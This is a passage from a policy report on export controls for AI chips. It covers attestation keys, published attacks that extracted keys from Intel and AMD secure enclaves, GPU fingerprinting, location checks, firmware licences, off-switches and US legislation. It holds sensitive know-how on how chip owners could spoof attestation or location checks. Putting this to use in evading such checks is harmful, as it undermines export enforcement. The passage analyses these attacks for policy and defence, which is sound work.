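These calculations assume that the missing arithmetic units are still on the H20's die and work. If Nvidia left them out, there is nothing to unlock. Many owners bought the chip for inference and would have gained much less than the figures suggest. According to ChinaTalk, the H20, with its fast memory, is arguably already better at inference than an H100. Chips were also not scarce everywhere in China. Some data centres were using less than 20% of their capacity and selling off 48 GB RTX 4090Ds for $2,735 to $5,470 each, according to 3DTested's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

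The H20 also went on sale only in 2024, so its lock has had less time to fail than the CMP 170HX's did.

Lawful purchases of full chips could weaken the motive further. The US now allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China and takes a 25% fee, but few have arrived. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China also limits the purchases, possibly to fewer than 200,000 chips in total (The Straits Times (2026), in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). By late August the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 each (Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Each firm's US licence is thought to cover up to 100,000, but most of those must stay outside mainland China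 (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

The US has started to close the other routes. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. It also began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. That exception may leave a gap, because CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that both companies had Chinese owners.

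If these measures work, smuggled and rented chips will become more expensive, and unlocking an H20 will be worth more. The H20s are already in China, so export and import rules would not prevent it. A software break could reach all of them within weeks, but a physical attack would take much longer. Even if each of the dozen repair firms could handle 500 chips a month, they would need about 21 years to work through 1.5 million.

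## Keys inside chips that prove their identity

A smuggler can fool an inspector by moving serial-number stickers between chips. Most proposed AI controls would instead identify a chip by a secret key stored inside it. The chip signs reports with the key, and a checker can verify them remotely. Location verification, metering and licences that a server renews all need this. Intel and AMD have sold server processors with such keys for years, and researchers have repeatedly extracted the keys, often by attacks that the makers had never promised to stop.

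### How attestation works

Attestation takes five steps:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key in the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a key fused onto each GPU of the H100's generation and the one after it.
2. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. NVIDIA supplies its certificates through a public web service.
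3. The checker sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a reply that contains this number and a description of its firmware and settings.
5. The checker verifies the certificate with the maker's public key, and the reply with the chip's public key. It then compares the firmware with the versions it accepts.

The fresh number stops an owner from recording one good reply and sending it again. Without a further safeguard for firmware updates, an owner could load an old, flawed version, use the flaw to steal the key, and then sign reports describing the newest version. AMD's first protected server processors had this weakness, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026).

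AMD's later design gives each firmware version its own key. The processor starts from a secret in the hardware and repeatedly applies a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In simplified form, firmware version 10 gets the result after 245 rounds and version 11 the result after 244. Somebody who breaks version 10 can compute the keys of older versions by running more rounds, but would have to reverse a round to get the key of version 11. The scheme is secure as long as nobody obtains the original secret.

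Attestation doesn't show where a chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the internet connection that carries it. None stopped an attacker from passing on a genuine server's reply while diverting the customer's data to another machine. Location checks therefore also have to time the reply.

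### One leaked key, or one shared key

If each chip has its own key, a thief who copies one can impersonate only that chip. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip's identification number, so forged reports carry that number too. Once the checker learns of the theft, it can add the number to a list of revoked chips.

Under an export control, the person stealing the key would probbe the chip's owner, who has no reason to report the theft. The owner could move the chip abroad and leave a cheap computer with the key at the approved address. A checker might notice if both the chip and the computer answered, but a careful owner would let only the computer answer. Even after the key was revoked, the chip would keep working unless it also needed a licence.

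A leaked key does more damage if the checker verifies only that a chip is genuine, and not which chip it is, because someone can then use that one key to make any number of machines pass the check. A government that kept a list of exported chips could avoid this by expecting exactly one reply from each chip on the list. An owner who wanted to hide ten thousand chips would then need ten thousand keys.

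Shared keys are much worse than individual ones. Secret, a blockchain network worth $57 million, stored one master key in protected memory on all the computers that validate its transactions. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained the key by attacking a single computer, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. If AI chips of one model shared a signing key, anyone who extracted it could forge reports that a checker could not tell from genuine ones, and revoking the key would disqualify every honest owner. Designers might still be tempted to share keys, because individual keys let the checker track each customer's chips.

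Attackers could also steal keys from the maker's records. Sakurai notes that the maker knows each processor's attestation key or the secret behind it. A theft like the one Lapsus$ carried out at Nvidia could therefore expose many chips at once. A maker could avoid this by having each chip generate its own key and keeping no copy.

### The record of Intel's and AMD's protected areas

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) set aside a protected area of memory that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines in the same way. A cloud customer can use attestation to check that the protection is on before sending any data.

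Researchers have found ways around these protections almost every year. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on SGX and SEV-SNP in 2023 and on TDX in 2024. It also records that in 2022, machines were still rated as trusted months after researchers had disclosed flaws in them. A checker that revokes machines at once cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong, so it has a reason to wait.

Two attacks published in 2026 needed only software. Shen and Qin extracted the original secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors by exploiting flaws in the boot ROM and in the protection of the fuses. AMD had blocked reads of the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked writes. Control over fuse writes was also the weak point of Nvidia's CMP 170HX. The secret let Shen and Qin forge reports for any firmware version. AMD had mentioned the boot ROM flaw in a 2021 security bulletin without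 giving details, and nobody had publicly exploited it. In the other attack, described by Tom's Hardware, a dishonest cloud company could use altered start-up firmware to read customers' protected memory and forge reports.

Each processor in Shen and Qin's study has its own secret key, so an attacker has to extract each one separately. But a program can do this without anyone opening the machine, and separate keys limit the damage only if each one is laborious to extract.

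### Three physical attacks in 2025

Three studies in 2025 showed that physical attacks on these processors were also cheap. Battering RAM, by KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, used a small circuit board between the processor and memory to access protected data. WireTap, by Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the encrypted traffic between the processor and memory and deduced secrets from it. TEE.fail, by many of the same researchers, extended WireTap to the newer type of memory in current servers.

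| Attack | Access needed | Stated equipment cost | Products affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the server's motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV |
| WireTap | Access to the server's memory connection | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Access to the server's memory connection | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia's attestation indirectly |

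The WireTap figure is from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM together. Chuang and colleagues contrast their own cost with the roughly $170,000 cited in earlier work, for which they reference Lee, Jung and colleagues' 2020 study, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They think the earlier figure was far too high, and they kept their own costs down by using old, second-hand equipment. Prices did not fall enough in five years to explain the difference. A government should be wary of overestimating the cost in the same way when told that an attack on an AI chip needs a laboratory.

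All three attacks exploited the fact that the processors encrypt the same data in the same place identically every time, which lets an observer match patterns. SGX on older consumer processors did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up the stronger method so that servers could protect up to 1 TB. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

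The attack affected Nvidia's GPUs, though the researchers extracted no key from an Nvidia chip, because the GPUs' protected mode works only alongside an Intel or AMD processor with its own protected area. After breaking the Intel side, Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI programs without protection while passing the check. The GPU's signature was genuine, but the software they tested did not confirm that the GPU was in the machine being checked.

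According to the researchers' own summary, the keys that TEE.fail took from AMD's processor belonged to a program running inside a protected virtual machine, although Unmitigated Risk lists TEE.fail as extracting the attestation keys of both Intel and AMD. The researchers did obtain an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its updates and a fully trusted rating, so a checker could not have spotted the problem from the firmware version. The WireTap team had already obtained one from older Intel processors, and told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone could then "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

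### When the owner is the attacker

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a formal vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, because its memory encryption offers only limited protection against people with physical access. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD planned no countermeasures because it considered physical attacks out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). AMD has sometimes done more than it promised. In December 2025, it released updates for a different physical attack on its security processor (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

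Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for cloud computing, because nearly all the attackers a customer fears work through software. The server is in a guarded building, and the cloud company would lose business if its technicians were caught tampering. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, treats the 2025 studies as confirmation that AMD was right to exclude physical attacks.

Under an export control, the suspected attacker is the chip's owner, who controls the building, employs the technicians and can work on a machine for months. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how the machine is physically protected, but a government that could be sure of this protection would hardly need attestation. Inspections might not help either, since KU Leuven's researchers say their attack leaves no trace, and a copied key still works after the attacker removes the equipment.

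Some blockchain networks had already relied on attestation in this way, letting anybody join from anywhere if their computer could attest to a genuine protected area. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator in BuilderNet, a system that handles millions of dollars of Ethereum transactions a month, could steal secrets and trade on them without detection. Afterwards, several such projects began accepting only machines in known data centres.

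Sakurai proposes a general version of this remedy and expects no robust hardware fix soon. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each processor it holds, and the checker looks for this certificate as well as the chip maker's. The extra check takes about five milliseconds, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The scheme would suit well-known cloud companies in friendly countries, but it assumes that the organisation is honest and keeps attackers away from its machines. A company willing to show inspectors dummy servers would also be willing to sign certificates for chips it had already shipped elsewhere.

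A government could instead require chips to resist attacks by their owners as a condition of the export licence, so that makers had to design and test for it. That would not guarantee success. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) points out that some protected areas in smartphones were built to resist physical attack, and researchers have broken those too.

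### Sealing the key in

One way to protect the key is to make the chip's package hard to open. O'Gara and colleagues consider robust protection against tampering essential, possibly against attackers as capable as a state. The 2025 attacks all tapped the connection between a processor and separate memory modules. An AI GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, so that connection is less exposed. But a key stored in fuses is still vulnerable, because an attacker who opens the package can photograph the fuses under a microscope.

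A package that erased the key when somebody cut into it, like the IBM 4758, would protect the key better, but it would be hard to cool and would complicate repairs. A technician who replaced faulty memory might wipe the chip's identity, and the maker would then have to decide whether to issue a new one to an owner who might have opened the package for reasons other than repair.

### Recognising a chip by its behaviour

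The other approach is to store no key. No two chips are identical, because tiny variations in manufacturing make some transistors and wires slightly faster than others. A circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns these variations into a number that the maker can neither choose nor copy.

Bellemare distinguishes two types. The first produces the same secret key each time the chip is switched on, so an attacker who photographs the fuses finds nothing. Manufacturers already use it widely in small connected devices. An attacker may still be able to capture the key while the chip is using it. The second type answers a very large number of challenges directly, each with its own response. It suits identification better, but attackers have used machine learning to predict the responses, and nobody has yet shown such a design to be secure.

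*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to recognise current GPUs without a special circuit. A program makes the GPU's processor blocks race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they arrive differs slightly from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A random number from the checker, called a seed, sets how long each block waits before joining the race, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. The maker would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and the checker would later use each seed once.

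Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip for each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chips from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

These results are good for a first test, but 24 chips is a small sample. The interval still includes an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 150 false alarms in each round of checks on 10,000 chips. A larger group would also contain more chips that resemble each other. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of wear.

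Recording the fingerprints would also take time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds. If the maker recorded every seed eight times, as in the study, a chip checked once a day for five years would need about 12 hours of measurement before sale. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours.

The program's long running time is a bigger problem for checking location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. An owner who made the program run 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds. Because the signal has to travel there and back, that is enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km, more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to southern China. A usable version would have to finish much sooner or be very hard to speed up.

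Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can imitate a chip quickly enough without having it. Their program resembles the second type of PUF, which machine learning has defeated. An owner could run the program almost 30,000 times a day on a single chip and train a model on the results. Nobody has reported trying this. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who had learned to imitate one could not be sure of passing the next check.

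A fingerprint also does not show which firmware the chip is running, so a meter or an operating licence would still need signed reports, and therefore a key. A location check could use both a fingerprint and a key, so that an owner who had copied the key would also have to imitate the chip.

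## The proposed AI-chip controls and their closest precedents

Location verification is the only proposed AI-chip control that has moved past the design stage. Nvidia announced in early December 2026 that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use it. Ansari rates it as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no basic research. Meters, off-switches and sealed guard processors "require R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype.

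| Control | Ansari's rating | What must stay secret or intact | Closest earlier case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location verification by timing | Near-term | Each chip's signing key | Attestation keys in Intel's server processors |
| Licences and meters in firmware | Near-term on existing security features, but R&D to resist a state | The signing keys, the boot ROM and the usage counters | Intel On Demand |
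| Off-switches spread through the chip | Requires R&D | The licence issuer's key and most of the switches | Xbox One |
| FlexHEG, a guard processor in a sealed enclosure | Requires R&D | The enclosure, and the software and keys inside it | IBM 4758 |

According to a CNAS estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, which would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the work had started in December 2026, the designs would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, in which case governments could no longer get the controls into most chips by regulating a few firms.

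### Location verification

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a challenge and times the signed reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay can rule out distant locations but doesn't reveal the chip's exact position. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, a chip on a fibre connection is at most 500 km away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious checker would allow 750 km. A chip 2,500 km away could not answer in under 17 milliseconds even by radio. The chip's owner can make it look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer.

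Much of location verification's appeal is that it is cheap and could work on chips already sold. Nvidia would need only a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate with the trusted servers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that setting up such a scheme and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Ansari notes that it would need several dozen trusted servers.

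*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), more cautiously calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", perhaps because its scheme also includes central record-keeping and physical inspections.

CSET assessed whether each way of locating a chip was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning fails partly because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an owner could stage them or generate the video with AI, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out.

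The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, inspections and timing checks. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers. The comparison depends on how often a timing check would catch a diverted chip, and there is no public record of how well timing checks work against real smugglers. CSET would still use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

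CSET also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows the need for this, because each seller could see only its own sales. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

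Nvidia has already built its own timing system. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described it as an optional software update that used signal delays and the chips' attestation features. A year later, Nvidia made the product, called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs. The tool verifies the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

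The requirement as announced doesn't cover other kinds of buyer, such as a company that runs its own data centre. CSET's plan would also have an outside body certified by BIS run the servers used for checking, to avoid conflicts of interest, whereas Fleet Intelligence belongs to the company that sold the chips.

The strongest objection to any timing check is that a smuggler can disconnect the chip. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, or it may be broken, in storage or on a private network. If 2% of a million exported chips failed to answer for innocent reasons, investigators would have to account for 20,000 chips. IAPS notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when it is convenient to divert them. CSET concludes that timing checks have significant shortcomings that limit their net value and have received too little attention.

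A smuggler who wanted the chip to keep passing the location check would have to copy its key. Researchers have done this with Intel's server processors but not, publicly, with an Nvidia GPU. The check has no further safeguard against a copied key, because a computer at the approved address could use the key to respond correctly.

A timing check doesn't need to be unbreakable to be useful. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible. The known rings showed inspectors dummy servers and moved serial-number stickers. Neither trick would produce a signed reply, so a timing check would force smugglers to attack the chips or accept that they would go missing from the records.

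### Licences and meters in firmware

A location check can reveal that a chip has been diverted, but it leaves the chip running. An operating licence would make the chip nearly useless once the licence expired. Under offline licensing, a scheme from the research organisation RAND, the GPU would then fall to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. The remaining 1% is presumably there so that the chip can still load a new licence.

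RAND cited Intel On Demand, which also used signed licence files, as evidence that such a scheme was commercially viable, but Intel has since closed On Demand. The incentives are also very different, because a company that declined an Intel licence lost only some optional accelerators, whereas the owner of an unlicensed AI chip would lose 99% of a product that can cost $30,000.

Location verification mainly needs each chip's own key to stay secret, but a firmware licence depends on several parts that all chips of a model share. An attacker could steal the key that signs licences, steal the key that signs firmware, or look for a flaw in the boot ROM. A boot ROM flaw like the one in the Nintendo Switch would unlock every chip of that model already sold. James Petrie proposed a firmware off-switch as the quickest kind to deploy, but his later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, warns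 that such mechanisms have single points of failure, which a skilled physical attacker could target.

A licence could limit how much work a chip does instead of how long it runs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. RAND suggests adapting these counters and adding circuitry that enforces the licence's limit.

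Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a meter and the weakest against a hostile owner. Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them, so an owner who took over the firmware could probably falsify the count. On Demand's signed record of use is a better model for a meter.

A cap on total operations has one advantage over Nvidia's mining limiter because the chip doesn't need to recognise its workload. But the cap would limit permitted and forbidden work alike, so a licence that allows a cloud company to answer customers' requests all day might also allow a training run. Setting the limit would require knowing something about each customer's business.

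Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and saving stronger designs for agreements between countries that distrust each other. A cooperative company has little reason to falsify the counters' readings, so the counters would mostly catch mistakes and save the company from having to prove its figures another way.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

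Petrie's newer design removes the single point of failure by repeating the lock thousands of times. Each copy, a small circuit called a security block, controls a simple but essential operation such as adding numbers or routing data. If enough blocks disable their operations, the chip produces wrong results.

A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
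2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops its part of the chip when none is left.

Petrie made the chip stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown place. The allowance resets at power-on, so a chip that a smuggler unplugged for shipping would be locked on arrival. This closes the gap that On Demand's meter left for chips in unpowered storage.

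Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Manufacturers could build the blocks from standard components, and chip designers already include many circuits from other firms.

The main version of the block contains only a public key, built into the silicon, and nothing in it has to stay secret, so an attacker who photographed the whole chip would learn nothing useful. The random numbers must be unpredictable, because an owner who could make a block repeat one could reuse an old licence. With 128-bit numbers, the chance of an accidental repeat is negligible. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block got two licences a day, they would receive about 36 trillion licences in five years, and the chance that a new number matched an old one would be about one in 10 trillion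 trillion.

Under those assumptions, a million chips would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 every second. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the issuer's key. People couldn't review each signature at that rate, so the parties' computers would have to cooperate automatically, and an attacker could target the software that decides whom to approve. Petrie also proposes separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from one theft. Losing a key would be as bad as leaking it, since the chips that depended on it would stop for good, so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several places.

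Petrie designed the blocks to stop a secret project with $1 billion and good hardware skills from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Spending the whole sum on 10,000 chips would come to $100,000 each, twice the $50,000 a smuggler charged in one deal Epoch AI found. Petrie's ambitious threat model covers states, which are harder to stop because they may have people inside the chip's design or manufacture.

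The closest precedent is the Xbox One, because Petrie's design shares most of its defences against fault injection. On the console, each disturbance succeeded 1% of the time. An attacker who had the same success rate against each block and tried once a second would need about 12 days to unlock 10,000 blocks. If each success unlocked a block for only a day, the first blocks would shut down again long before the attacker reached the last.

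That calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, which is the main thing a prototype would have to prove. A disturbance to the power supply reaches the whole chip, so Petrie randomises the timing of the checks to keep one pulse from catching many blocks at once. A design mistake would be worse, because all 10,000 identical blocks would share it and anyone who found it would have a class break. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography or none. Some of these alternatives store secrets on the chip, so they reduce the risk of a shared flaw but bring back the risk that someone extracts the secrets.

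An owner might also be able to rewrite programs to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls, so auditors would have to check that every path goes through several blocks. Petrie also recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Intel failed to burn the fuses it had described on Alder Lake, which is a good reason to inspect chips this way even when the maker has no bad intentions.

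### A guard processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), which Petrie also co-wrote, takes the opposite approach and puts all the checking in one well-protected place. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. If a sensor detects a break-in, the enclosure erases its keys and can burn fuses that permanently disable the chip.

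Because the guarantee processor has access to the work itself, it could enforce more detailed rules than a counter could. According to Ansari, it could record how much computation a training run used without double-counting, identify the training data by its digital fingerprint, and show that a developer had not performed certain operations. Governments could change the rules later by updating the software. The designers recommend using a published processor design, such as OpenTitan, so that countries that distrust each other could all inspect it.

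The obvious precedent for FlexHEG is the IBM 4758, a security module used by banks. Its enclosure resisted tampering, but attackers could extract keys using its permitted commands. FlexHEG's rules would be far more complicated than those of a device for checking PINs, and every rule the software supports gives attackers something else to test. Publishing the design helps reviewers find mistakes in these rules before the chips ship, but it also helps attackers.

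The second doubt is about performance and maintenance. All the AI chip's traffic would pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari says no published work has measured how much this would slow the chip down. A large training run depends on fast connections between chips, so even a small delay might matter. The enclosure would also make cooling and repairs harder, as any sealed package does.

FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they say that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules are, and that high physical security could take several years. An early version with a weaker enclosure would suit owners who fear being caught tampering, but it would be a poor choice for chips going to a government willing to break them open.

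### What Congress was about to require

The control closest to becoming law is the weakest of the four. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clause, which gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been diverted. The mechanism must use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. This seems to exclude Petrie's off-switches and FlexHEG, which don't exist yet.

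The Act would let the Commerce Department choose from a list of acceptable mechanisms, so timing checks wouldn't be required. The list includes regular site visits and, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), written assurances from companies. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, objects that regular visits would let owners prepare, and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The case of the smugglers who set out dummy servers for inspectors supports this objection. Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, criticises the bill's ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms, which might leave it ineffective while harming US chip makers.

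CSET's advice is closer to the Act's approach. Each company would choose its own method at first, so that industry could test several, and BIS would later impose the best ones. The risk is that companies would choose written assurances and the testing would never happen.

The industry has mainly argued that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

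Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the informal remark. Nvidia's requirement that foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because the company would hardly impose it if it thought locating chips was infeasible. The association may still be right in its separate complaint that the method is untested against determined owners.

By December 2026 the Act was one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders wanted to attach to the annual defence authorisation bill. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so supporters of other measures try to attach them to it.

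The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but insisted that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The Council on Foreign Relations called the answers on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed evasive.

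The hearing resolved few questions about past events. Committee chairman Tim Scott demanded that Nvidia keep all documents relating to the matter (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and some senators talked of summoning Nvidia's board.

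Scott's support for the chip bills mattered more for the legislation. He backed them for the first time on the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed before joining the defence package, and that leaders expected to publish the text within days. If the Act passed that month with the House committee's deadline, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to require a mechanism.

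### The objections of Nvidia and China

Nvidia sums up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The argument against a kill switch is that others could steal or copy the means of using it. A thief with the licence issuer's key could run smuggled chips freely, and a saboteur who destroyed the key could shut down hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. Petrie treats both as real threats, and wants licences to last for days so that a broken connection doesn't immediately stop lawful work.

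This objection is strong against off-switches and operating licences, but weak against a location check, which can't stop a chip from working. The Chip Security Act separates the two. In *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group says the Act forbids such mechanisms, but the quoted clause only means that the Act doesn't require them. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could demand one.

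Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs. Nvidia's warning that tracking would lead to kill switches therefore has some basis, although the Chip Security Act itself does not include them.

China raised the same fear before any of this was law. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that China's government summoned Nvidia's representatives in late July 2025 over US plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20. In the same article, a senior US official says Washington was discussing software or physical changes to chips. China's stated reason, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses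 Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), was that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely.

There is no public evidence that the H20 could do either. The allegation may have grown out of proposals in which American researchers described what chips could be made to do. It may also have suited Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence package, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

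An operating licence would give China's complaint a factual basis, because an American agency or company could then decide whether a Chinese data centre kept running. Ansari expects many other states to find that unacceptable too, and calls remote disabling speculative for political reasons even where it is technically possible. Some designers would require a majority of several governments to agree before a chip could be disabled. Nobody has worked out in detail which governments would have a vote, or what would happen to the chips if one of them stopped replying.

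## What broke, how fast and at what cost, and how far it carries over to AI chips

Most of the proposed AI-chip controls are still designs, so earlier locks are the best evidence of how well they would hold up against an owner who wanted to defeat them. The table compares these earlier locks on five measures. Published accounts seldom mention whether an unlock left traces, so most of the last column is inferred from how each unlock worked.

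| Lock (year of sale) | Time to first public break | Effort of finding it | Cost of each further unit | Repair of units already sold | Trace for an inspector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD Phenom II X3 cores (2009) | Under 2 weeks | One enthusiast | A motherboard setting, though many chips had faulty cores | Partial; board makers resisted | None after a reset |
| Radeon HD 6950 shaders (2010) | About 2 weeks | Owners | A free firmware change | None | None after restoring the firmware |
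| AVX-512 on Alder Lake (2021) | Available at launch | Board makers | A motherboard setting | Partial, by an update owners could decline | None after a reset |
| RTX 3060 mining limit (2021) | Under 3 weeks | None; Nvidia released the driver | A free download | None | None |
| Revised mining limit (2021) | 3 months for 70% of full speed, about a year for all of it | Mining software firms | A program | New cards only | None |
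| GeForce virtual-machine check | Within one driver version | One developer | A software setting | Repeated, until Nvidia dropped the check | None |
| Nvidia card-sharing lock (2014) | 7 years | One developer | A free program | None known | None |
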